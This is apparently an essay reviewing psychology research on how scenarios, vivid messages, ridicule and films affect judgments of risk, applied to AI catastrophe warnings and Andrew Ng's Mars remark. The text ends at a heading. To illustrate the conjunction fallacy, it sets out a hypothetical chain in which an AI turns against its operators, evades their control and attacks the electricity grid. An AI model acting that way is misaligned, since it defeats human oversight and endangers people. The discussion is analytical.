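Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. Derek Koehler proposed a different explanation in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments. He argued that people imagine an event by temporarily assuming that it happens and seeing how well the evidence fits, and that they neglect the alternatives while doing so. On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it, so a story doesn't need to be vivid to have this effect.

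The effect has turned up in experiments on elections, sport, illness and psychiatric patients. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe the overestimation of named outcomes as a pervasive bias in probability judgement that is particularly strong when people have first imagined or explained the outcome. But much of the evidence comes from groups of about a hundred students or fewer, tested before researchers commonly published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The original experiments by Carroll, Gregory and Sherman do not seem to have been repeated with a large sample and a plan published in advance. The general effect is fairly well supported, but its size and Sherman's finding that difficulty imagining an outcome reverses it are uncertain.

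### Why detail lowers the probability of a story

A published disaster scenario, such as *AI 2027*, asks readers to imagine a whole chain of events. The probability of the chain can never be higher than that of any event in it. Suppose Marta, the dentist, works through a story of this kind and gives each step a probability, assuming that everything before it has happened:

| Step in the story | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of the story so far |
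|---|---|---|
| By 2050 a company has AI that does most of its research | 60% | 60% |
| The AI begins to work against its operators | 20% | 12% |
| The operators fail to stop it | 50% | 6% |
| It attacks the electricity grid first | 25% | 1.5% |
| The company is American | 60% | 0.9% |

The figures are invented, but the values in the last column would fall at each step whatever figures she chose, unless she was certain of that step. Adding the electricity grid makes the story easier to picture but a quarter as probable.

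The general danger does not become less probable when the author adds the grid. Marta still thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that the operators fail to stop the AI, and that 6 per cent includes all the other ways it could begin.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow this rule. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half judged a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 2.2 per cent for the flood from any cause and 3.1 per cent for the flood caused by the earthquake. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, since every such Californian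 flood is also a North American flood.

Experienced forecasters also gave a detailed scenario a higher probability than the broader event that included it. That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14 per cent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although the difference was only a third of a percentage point.

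A cause or motive seems to be an especially persuasive detail. In another problem, students read about a businessman convicted of smuggling and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee. Specifying this motive rules out revenge and self-defence, but makes the killing easier to understand.

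Drawing on informal observation, Kahneman and Tversky suggested in *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981) that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If they are right, people overestimate a scenario's probability more as it gets longer. Seven independent steps that each have an 80 per cent chance will all happen only about 21 per cent of the time, but a reader who finds no weak link may feel close to 80 per cent confident.

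### How well the conjunction fallacy holds up

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combined event more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. When they left out the description of Linda, almost nobody made the mistake.

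Critics argue that people may hear "probable" as "credible", or take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In one of several tests of this explanation, Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller, fewer than before. *The Conjunction Effect* reports a substantial rate of errors even when researchers removed the description and gave people rewards and feedback for correct answers. The conjunction fallacy is among the better replicated results in this field, though how common it is depends a great deal on the wording.

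The way a question is asked can greatly reduce the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did. When students first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55, the rate fell to 11 per cent.

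Another objection to the flood experiment is that each student saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Some who judged the plain flood may not have thought of Californian earthquakes, and the scenario would have usefully reminded them. Their group's 2.2 per cent may therefore have been the worse estimate. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses only how added detail misleads, and invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probability.

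### Possibilities that nobody mentions

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list the ways a system can fail. *Fault trees*, a 1978 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes an experiment in which people saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The reasons were sorted into branches such as the battery and the fuel system, with a last branch for all other problems. One group saw the full tree and attributed about 8 per cent of failures to the last branch. Another group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39 per cent. If the second group had noticed the gap, it should have put about 47 per cent under "all other problems", but it put only 14 per cent there.

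People were thus quite insensitive to what the diagram left out. Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important. Edward Russo and Karen Kolzow found the same shortfall in the last branch in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They tested three explanations and attributed the shortfall mostly to availability, meaning that people failed to think of the missing causes.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned such findings into a formal theory in 1994. In support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

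support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The theory's main claim is that spelling out what a description includes usually increases its support. Suppose that, for Marta, "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI causes no catastrophe" has a support of 19, so she judges the probability of a catastrophe to be 1/20, or 5 per cent. A friend then replaces the first phrase with "an engineered pandemic, a war started by software, a seizure of the power grid or any other AI catastrophe", and its support doubles to 2. Her judged probability rises to 2/21, about 9.5 per cent, although the new phrase covers the same events. If the friend had instead spelled out the ways things could go well, doubling the 19, her judged probability would have fallen to 1/39, about 2.6 per cent.

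Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the percentage of deaths in the United States from different causes. Students who judged natural causes as a single category estimated 58 per cent. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the estimates were 32 per cent as a single category and 53 per cent as the sum of accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

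Later work by Steven Sloman and colleagues, reported in 2004, limited the theory. When people gave a single estimate for a whole category, mentioning typical examples had no effect, and mentioning atypical ones lowered the estimate. Asking for a separate estimate for each part, as Tversky and Koehler did with the deaths, raises the total more reliably. A speaker who illustrates AI risk with a strange example could therefore make the whole category seem less likely, much as Sherman's students judged a disease less likely when they struggled to imagine its symptoms.

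### Tetlock's experts

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reported testing scenario exercises on political experts. Businesses and governments use these exercises to make planners less sure that the future will resemble the present. Tetlock asked the experts for the probabilities of several possible futures, such as Canada holding together or losing Quebec. He then had them think through detailed stories of how these futures could come about, and asked for the probabilities again.

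In Tetlock's experiments, specialists who considered detailed scenarios raised their probabilities for one future after another, until the total exceeded 100 per cent. The futures excluded one another, so some of the figures had to be too high. Estimates moved most among the specialists Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were generally his better forecasters, but here their willingness to entertain possibilities seems to have worked against them. "Hedgehogs", who interpreted everything through one big idea, could more easily dismiss stories that didn't fit it.

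Suppose a specialist ends up with 60 per cent for an intact Canada, 50 per cent for a looser federation and 40 per cent for a break-up. Dividing each figure by the total of 150 gives 40, 33 and 27 per cent. These add up to 100, but the method assumes every figure was inflated in the same proportion. If the specialist had heard three stories about break-up and one about continuity, the break-up figure would probably need a larger cut. In fact Canada stayed together, and the scenario exercise had made forecasts of change less accurate.

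### Correction or inflation

When a scenario raises an estimate, the new estimate may be more or less accurate, and where records exist, we can check. Around 92 per cent of American deaths were from natural causes, so listing those causes brought the Stanford students' estimate closer to the truth, raising it from 58 to 73 per cent. Listing unnatural causes raised their estimate from 32 to 53 per cent, further from the actual figure of about 8 per cent. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people tend to overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate that of common ones, so a detailed story about a rare cause will often raise an estimate that is already too high.

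Speculative technology risks have no such records, but we can still examine why an estimate rose. Suppose Marta's 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe consists of 3 per cent for war and 2 per cent for everything else she has thought of. She then reads a scenario about an engineered pandemic. If she had never considered one and now gives it 1 per cent, she has a good reason to move to 6. If she had already included it in "everything else", she should stay at 5. If she moves to 15 but can't name anything she learned, the scenario's detail probably caused the increase.

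A forecaster can also estimate the parts of a scenario separately. For the Californian flood, she could estimate the chance of a large enough earthquake, then the chance that such an earthquake would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and multiply the two. A 10 per cent chance of the earthquake and a 5 per cent chance of the flood would give 0.5 per cent, so a forecaster who had said 3.1 per cent would have to revise at least one of her estimates. Her estimate for a flood this deadly from any cause must then be at least 0.5 per cent, because it includes floods caused by earthquakes.

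Another check is to tell an equally detailed story with a different ending. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) asked people to explain one or two hypothetical outcomes before judging how likely the outcomes were. People who explained one outcome judged it more likely, but explaining two removed this bias. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first, because people who had explained two outcomes began to consider others unprompted. Someone who has read a story of AI takeover could therefore write out how the same decade might go without one. If their estimate drops back to where it started, the rise probably came from thinking about only one outcome. The exercise can't show whether the original estimate was right.

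A scenario can also help people take in figures they already have access to. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes an online experiment that the neuroscientist Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues at Duke University ran with 735 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants imagined a personal scenario involving infection before guessing the risk of meeting an infected person in their area and learning the real figure. The correction changed people's sense of risk more when they had imagined the COVID scenario first, and the effects were still present one to three weeks later. The real figure also kept the scenario from exaggerating the danger, and nobody can supply such a figure for an AI catastrophe.

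### Vivid messages in general

A message can be vivid without describing a scenario, for example by using concrete language, a photograph or the case of one named person. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little evidence that such features persuade people. Colourful wording and pictures mostly made no difference. The main exception was individual case histories, which often influenced people more than statistics did.

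Taylor and Thompson suspected that laboratory experiments might be hiding an effect of vividness. Participants have to read every message, whereas people elsewhere ignore most of what they could read. Vividness might therefore matter mainly by attracting attention, which the usual experiment guarantees to vivid and dull messages alike. In a 1988 study by Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues, participants expected colourful messages to persuade other people better, even though colourful language had no such effect on their own attitudes. Campaigners who are sure that the Terminator sways the public may be making the same assumption.

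A 2016 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola found that vivid messages were more persuasive on average, though results varied a good deal, so the flat scepticism of 1982 no longer holds. In the same year, a meta-analysis of stories by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found an average correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs in line with it, or a *d* of about 0.35. The effects on attitudes and intentions were similar. Most of these studies used scales of agreement, so the results can't be converted into percentage points of credence.

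Stories and statistics also seem to influence people differently. Simon Zebregs and colleagues concluded from a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Traci Freling and colleagues found in 2020 that statistics were more persuasive than anecdotes overall, but anecdotes did better when the issue was a severe threat, concerned health or affected the listener personally. Human extinction is a severe threat that would affect the listener personally, so a story about it may be more persuasive than the average across all topics suggests.

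## Experiments on dismissive analogies, ridicule and joke threats

Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars compares a worry about AI to a silly one in a single sentence, without a story or statistics. Since the 1990s, communication researchers have run experiments on remarks of this kind, mostly to learn what audiences think of the person who makes them. Other researchers have tested ridicule, satire and a government campaign about zombies. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, and most of it measured attitudes or intentions, so applying it to Ng's remark takes some care.

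### The rebuttal analogy

In *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, Bryan Whaley starts from Aristotle's pattern for analogies, in which A is to B as C is to D. A and B come from the subject under discussion, and C and D come from something more familiar. In one of his examples, selling hardwood for firewood is like making hamburger out of a good steak.

A rebuttal analogy follows the same pattern but answers an opponent, comparing what they do or propose to something obviously foolish. For example, in 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz raised the possibility of a quick vote on military aid if a cease-fire in Nicaragua broke down. House Speaker Jim Wright compared this to negotiating a divorce in the middle of the wedding.

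Wright was arguing that talk of arms could spoil the cease-fire, just as talk of divorce at a wedding could spoil the marriage. He was also making Shultz look like a fool. Whaley and Holloway (1997), in *Rebuttal Analogy in Political Communication*, see this mixture of argument and attack as typical of rebuttal analogies. They think the form suits broadcast news because it is short and funny and leaves the audience to fill in the missing step. Whaley suspects that speakers choose it mainly for the attack, since there are more respected ways to argue.

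Rebuttal analogies vary in how much they argue and how much they ridicule. When the White House sent its budget director, Dick Darman, to criticise Bill Clinton's plan for the deficit, the journalist Al Hunt compared him to the Boston Strangler criticising street crime. Viewers learned nothing about Clinton's plan from the comparison. Other rebuttal analogies are nearly all argument. Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar* describes a cartoon by John Cook in which a man outdoors in winter concludes from the cold that global warming doesn't exist, and below it the same man concludes from the dark that the sun doesn't exist. Both inferences have the same form, so a reader who rejects the one about the sun has a good reason to reject the one about the climate. Ng's remark can't work this way because it relies on a premise about timing and doesn't expose a faulty inference.

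### What the joke adds to a plain argument

In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), Whaley tested how using a rebuttal analogy affects a speaker's reputation. Participants received one of four messages containing a rebuttal analogy, or a version of the same message that made the rebuttal without one. They judged the speaker who used the analogy less ethical and less competent. Using four messages makes it less likely that one unusually nasty analogy caused the result.

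Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, used the same design and also measured attitudes. Participants who received the analogy liked the person using it less. The analogy also affected how they processed the message, as measured by their thoughts about it and their memory of its arguments, but their attitudes did not differ significantly from those of people who received the plain version.

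Both groups received a rebuttal, so the experiment shows only that adding the analogy to the plain argument had no detectable effect. Both versions may have persuaded people, or neither. Testing whether Ng's joke changes minds compared with no rebuttal would require a third group that hears nothing. A non-significant difference also doesn't rule out a small real effect. With 100 people in each group, an experiment would miss a true effect of *d* = 0.2 about seven times in ten.

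Speakers can also make these analogies harsher or milder. In three further experiments, researchers varied how ironic the comparison was, and the results supported the view that irony lets speakers control how strongly they argue and how strongly they attack. One analogy in this work likens burning fossil fuels instead of developing solar power to volunteering to urinate in one's own drinking water. A milder version might liken it to renting a house one could afford to buy. Ng's long 2015 version was probably a milder attack than his 2016 one-liner, though nobody seems to have tested the two against each other.

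### Answering a view the opponent doesn't hold

Rebuttal analogies often misrepresent the other side as well as mocking it. For example, Ng talks of AI "turning evil", but Emilia Javorsky and others who warn about AI don't think it is malevolent. A listener who knows this may feel that Ng has rebutted a view his opponents don't hold.

Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, measured how much a speaker loses by misrepresenting an opponent. He ran three preregistered experiments, each with 200 people. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated A's position accurately, restated it inaccurately or skipped the restatement, then gave the same argument for the other charity in all three versions.

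On a seven-point scale, participants rated B about 0.35 points less trustworthy when B misrepresented A than when B gave no restatement (*d* about 0.3). In a separate experiment, new participants rated B about 0.67 points less reasonable when B misrepresented A (*d* about 0.5). An accurate restatement did not improve B's ratings.

Younis had expected the distortion to make B less persuasive too, but agreement with B differed by only 0.03 points between the distorted version and the one with no restatement, with a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point. Participants' choice of charity did not differ significantly either. This null result is more informative than most because Younis had planned for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.18.

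He suggests that participants judged B's manners separately from B's reasons. If so, that limits how far the finding applies to Ng, because B always gave a real argument. In the short versions of the Mars remark, the analogy is the whole argument, so a listener who finds it unfair has no other reason to agree.

Younis reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. In 2009 Bizer, Kozak and Holterman asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates, one of whom sometimes distorted the other's position. The distortion helped that candidate when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but had no effect when they believed it was in their own. Schumann and colleagues found that people agreed less with speakers who distorted an opponent's view. The candidate experiment is more helpful for identifying who might be susceptible, because it suggests that distortion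 works on people who have little reason to think hard.

### Ridicule as a way to change beliefs

Researchers have used conspiracy theories to compare ridicule with a reasoned reply and with no reply. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) played Hungarian adults a recording that blamed the country's troubles on bankers, Jews and the European Union. Each participant then heard one of four other recordings. One rebutted the theory with figures and logic. Another mocked its contradictions and the sort of people who believe it, mentioning believers in Lizard Men. A third asked for empathy with the people the theory blames, and the control group heard a weather forecast. The analysis covers the 709 people who listened to the end.

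Agreement with the theory fell slightly after ridicule (*d* = 0.11) and after the reasoned reply (*d* = 0.13), and hardly changed after the weather forecast. The drop after ridicule was roughly 3 points on a scale 80 points wide. Compared with the control group's final scores, the effect was *d* = 0.27 for the reasoned reply and *d* = 0.20 for ridicule. The ridicule effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The ridicule recording also addressed the theory's logical flaws, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mockery from that of reasoning.

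Orosz and colleagues explain the effect of ridicule by social distance. Almost nobody wants to belong to a group that people laugh at, so listeners move away from the group's belief. This could happen whether or not the belief is true, but the experiment tested only a false one.

On other topics, humorous corrections seem to work about as well as serious ones. *Fighting lies with facts or humor* (2022), a preregistered experiment with 849 people, found that satirical and ordinary fact-checks were equally effective at reducing agreement with false information about crime rates. *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (2019) found that both approaches reduced misperceptions about the HPV vaccine, but neither did so for climate change or gun control. If jokes have an advantage over plain rebuttals, it is probably that more people hear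 them and pass them on.

People who already hold the belief may react worse to ridicule. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, an interview study of people who had joined and later left anti-scientific communities, concludes that mockery is ineffective for debunking and may make believers defensive. Such interviews depend on people's memories of changing their minds and leave out anyone a joke deterred from joining.

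### Gentle satire about AI

One large experiment did concern AI. In October 2020 Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, in *Wit meets wisdom*, showed 2,212 Americans a Twitter conversation that began with a fictional scientist's cartoon about self-driving cars. Participants saw a version with satire, a version that gave machines human traits, a version with both, or, in the control group, the same information without a joke.

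The humorous versions amused people more, although the type of humour explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in amusement. People who were more amused liked the scientist more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each extra point of amusement. They were also more inclined to call the conversation a legitimate source of scientific information. These links are correlations, because the researchers could control which cartoon people saw but not how funny they found it.

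Whaley found that a joke made its user less likeable, whereas in Frank and colleagues' study amusement was associated with greater liking. The most likely reason for the difference is that Dr Devon had no opponent. Frank and colleagues deliberately chose light-hearted satire and warn that harsher satire might backfire, so the two results are consistent if audiences mind the attack more than the humour. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including the medium and the two decades between them. Frank and colleagues also did not test whether the cartoon changed how dangerous people thought AI was.

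### The zombie campaign

The rebuttal analogy uses an impossible danger to dismiss a real one, but public health officials have also tried using impossible dangers to get people to prepare for real ones. On 16 May 2011, in *Preparedness 101*, a blog post for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Ali Khan (2011) invited Americans to get ready for a zombie apocalypse. He gave ordinary disaster advice, such as packing an emergency kit and agreeing on a place for the family to meet, on the idea that a household ready for zombies would be ready for a hurricane.

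The campaign succeeded as publicity. According to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015), the blog went from about 80 page views an hour to about 30,000, and received more than 2.3 million within a week. *Zombies Gone Viral* puts the eventual audience for the post at nearly 5 million people. The agency's page *Zombie Preparedness* called the campaign "a very effective platform" for reaching new audiences.

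Julia Daisy Fraustino and Liang Ma tested how the CDC's zombie message affected readers in *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015). Newswise (2015) reports a sample of 232 college students. Each read either the zombie message or the same message with natural disasters in place of the zombies, presented as social media or traditional media. The medium made no difference. Students who read the zombie version reported significantly weaker intentions to get a kit, make a plan, be prepared or look for more information. Fraustino and Ma think the joke made the subject seem less serious.

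The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show that the zombie post made anyone less willing to prepare than before. It shows that the post did less good than a serious one, or possibly more harm. *Communicating with children and adolescents about the risk of natural disasters*, a review, notes that intentions were fairly low in every condition, so even the serious version may not have achieved much. Fraustino and Ma also did not check whether anyone later packed a kit.

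The zombie post's larger audience could outweigh its weaker effect on each reader. At 80 views an hour, the blog would have had about 13,400 views in an ordinary week, and it had roughly 170 times as many after the zombie post appeared. If each view had the same chance of reaching somebody new, the post could have been one-hundredth as persuasive per reader and still have prompted more people to prepare. The students were also a captive audience, and many would never have opened a post about hurricanes. But if the zombie post put people off preparing, its larger audience would have meant more harm.

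The campaign is relevant to the dispute between Kelsey Piper and skluug over whether the Terminator discredits warnings or draws attention to them. The campaign's use of zombies seems to have done both. A campaigner who jokes about Skynet may likewise attract a crowd but make it take the subject less seriously. Zombies are a harder case than the Terminator, though, because a zombie attack is impossible, while a machine that resists its operators crudely depicts something researchers do worry about.

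### Who might be moved by the Mars remark

These experiments suggest that Ng's joke would work best on people with no settled view and little reason to form one, like the voters judging a candidate in a distant state. Someone who hears it in passing may come to feel that worrying about AI is slightly embarrassing. People who already regard AI safety as a fad will probably enjoy the joke too, but it can't reduce their worry much because they already have little.

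Ng's joke would probably repel people who already take the risk seriously, because it makes them look foolish, and people who know the arguments well enough to notice what it leaves out. Ng might lose less credibility than Whaley's speakers did. Most of his listeners already knew that he was a leading AI researcher, so one joke gave them little reason to doubt his competence. His expertise also makes the remark harder to study, because an expert's lack of worry is itself evidence about the risk.

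Suppose Marta, whose estimate for extinction is still 5 per cent, hears the remark and learns that a prominent AI researcher is unworried. If she gives that a likelihood ratio of 0.8, her estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. But Ng could have told her the same thing without mentioning Mars. To measure the effect of the joke, a researcher would have to compare it with a plain statement from the same expert. To measure the effect of the plain statement, the researcher would have to compare it with no statement.

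No published experiment seems to have tested how a dismissive analogy changes people's probability estimates. The closest studies ask for probabilities but don't isolate the effect of such an analogy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recorded the views of an audience at Harvard University, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts. Studies of rebuttal analogies and ridicule don't ask for probabilities. Orosz and colleagues define a belief as a subjective probability, but they too asked only how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 0 to 10.

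Such a test would also need far more people than most of these experiments had. If the joke lowered the average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, and answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, *d* would be 0.1. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect would require nearly 1,600 people in each group, about seven times as many as Fraustino and Ma had in their whole experiment.

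## Studies of films, science-fiction audiences and people's stated reasons

If fiction changes what people believe about technology, the effect should be easiest to find in people who watch films. A film lasts about two hours, compared with a few seconds for a joke about Mars, and many people have watched dozens of films about dangerous machines. Researchers have looked for this effect by showing people films and by asking large samples what they already watch. Most of these studies measured worry or support, and only a few asked people how likely they thought any outcome was.

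### A disaster film about the climate

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film released in May 2004, shows global warming shutting down the Atlantic currents that help keep Europe mild, and a new ice age arriving within days. The film absurdly speeds up a possibility that climate scientists were seriously discussing. Nobody had a record from which to estimate the chance of a shutdown, and when Arnell and colleagues asked experts that year about abrupt climate change, several declined to answer because they thought the science too uncertain.

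In a grant summary on Grantome, the American researcher Anthony Leiserowitz predicted that the film *The Day After Tomorrow* would change how likely and how severe people thought the effects of climate change would be. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), he surveyed Americans in the week before the release and again four weeks later, including extra viewers of the film in the second survey. The State of SIE, a website about entertainment with social aims, reports that 83 per cent of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. Viewers also thought various effects on the United States were more likely, and were more inclined to think the climate could change abruptly.

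Both results are in the direction Leiserowitz predicted, but his viewers had chosen to see a film about climate change, and some were probably already more concerned than average. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap and one adult in ten saw it, the share of concerned Americans would have risen by only about one point.

People who buy tickets to a film may already differ from those who don't, so *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) compared the same viewers before and after watching. About 300 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, filled in a questionnaire before the film and a nearly identical one straight after it. To hide their interest in climate change, the researchers listed it among problems such as terrorism and AIDS, and said they came from the local university without mentioning its climate research centre.

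After the film, viewers were significantly more concerned about climate change, and many said they were strongly motivated to do something about it. But the same viewers thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had before the film. Lowe and colleagues also report that viewers had trouble telling the science from the drama. Perhaps watching ice engulf the Statue of Liberty leads people to associate any sudden change in climate with fiction, so they judge the real possibility less likely too.

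The Norwich study surveyed viewers before and after the film, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice in an evening. It also covered different events from the American survey, in a different country. Both studies found more concern among people who had seen the film, which is reasonably good evidence that it raised worry, at least for a while. Their findings on probability conflict, and neither design is strong enough to settle the matter. Lowe and colleagues held discussion groups with some of the viewers a month later, but claim only that the film changed attitudes in the short term.

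### A friendly robot and a cruel government

Random assignment avoids the problem that people who choose to see a film may already differ from those who don't. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two little-known films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has nothing to do with robots, is about journalists interviewing a man who says he has built a time machine. The two films absorbed their audiences almost equally, so any difference between the groups should have come from the robot.

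Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* said they had a much clearer idea of what a humanlike care robot would be. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale (*d* of more than 1), and it was almost as large when they answered again about two weeks later. Few studies in this field follow an effect for more than a few minutes. The result is less impressive because the questions asked, for example, whether the student could name chores that a robot might do for an old person, and the film had shown a robot doing them.

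The groups hardly differed in their willingness to use such a robot. The gap was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, with margins of error of about half a point. Appel and colleagues instead stress an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted their own principles better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomised only the film, so the later links in this chain are correlations, and somebody who already likes the idea of a robot carer may well report that it suits their principles. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology might put some people off it, which would help to explain why the overall effect was so small. They also expect that a film in which the machine is a product of human arrogance might produce worse attitudes.

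In an experiment, David Rapp and colleagues put information into stories and then quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used information from stories with fantastic settings, but less than they used the same kind of information from stories with everyday settings. People therefore seem to discount what they learn from science fiction, but not completely.

Dystopian stories, about cruel future societies, can change moral judgments. The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments, which they summarise on Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. One used 272 adults recruited online, and the other two used about 700 young people from American universities. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a tyrannical government makes teenagers fight to the death, and watched clips from the film. In one experiment, another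 group did the same with *Divergent*, a similar series. Control groups answered the questions without reading or watching anything first.

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, asked participants how justified various actions would be against a government that people see as unjust, on a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Across the three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 after *The Hunger Games* and 20 in the control groups, and the average for violent protest was 27 compared with 21. Acceptance of civil disobedience, which was already high, did not change, and neither did trust in politicians.

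Jones and Paris tested whether violent images alone would raise approval of violence by showing some students scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which had no significant effect. In the last experiment, some students read news reports and watched footage of the Thai anti-government protests of 2013 and 2014, including tear gas and injuries, and their approval of violence did not rise either. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest 7 points higher than the Thai group did, but only 5 points higher than students who had seen nothing, a gap that chance could have produced. The evidence that fiction has more effect than news is therefore weaker than the pooled evidence that fiction has an effect.

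The participants seem to have picked up the story's moral that it can be right to fight a wicked government. Jones and Paris asked these questions right after the clips and did not ask how likely tyranny was, so we don't know whether the change lasted or whether anyone came to expect a dystopia. A film about AI might work in a similar way. Viewers of *The Terminator* could become more convinced that people should resist hostile machines without changing their estimate of how likely such machines are.

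### Asking about killer robots

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether the phrase frightens people. In a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, she describes a survey of 1,000 Americans by the polling company YouGov. Half answered a question about "weapons", worded in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". Another question asked half about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and the other half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

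The wording made almost no difference. Under either name, a majority opposed the weapons and a majority supported a campaign to ban them. Nearly 40 per cent of all respondents strongly opposed the weapons.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied films directly, as they describe on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If being reminded of such films is enough to colour people's judgment, the half who saw the list first should have been more hostile to the weapons.

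Young and Carpenter found that asking people about films first had no significant effect, on average, on their opposition to autonomous weapons. The phrase "killer robots" had no significant effect either. (Another account of the null result for the phrase seems to describe the same survey, so the two count as one result.) People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than people who had not. Asking about films first increased opposition only among the keenest viewers, whom Young and Carpenter describe as a small part of the population.

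They conclude that the public dislikes these weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves. When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

I would put the parts of this result in different boxes.

The link between heavy viewing and opposition is a correlation, which could have several causes. The extra opposition among fans who had just gone through the film list is better evidence, because chance decided who saw the list first, but it comes from a small subgroup in a single survey. The null results for the whole sample are useful but not very precise. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is about 6 points either way, so the phrase "killer robots" could have changed the answers of a few people in a hundred, too small a difference to detect reliably.

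The null results may also have occurred because a question about machines that decide whom to kill brings the Terminator to mind, however it is worded. Both halves of the sample would then have already been thinking about the film, so a reminder would have had no effect. The survey can't show whether films never influenced the public or did so thirty years ago.

The campaigners may not have been trying to frighten the public. In the discussion under her 2013 post, Carpenter says people in the campaign had told her the phrase was always more about getting journalists interested. She thought it did affect media coverage, but a question about support doesn't measure that kind of attention.

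### Carpenter against Horowitz

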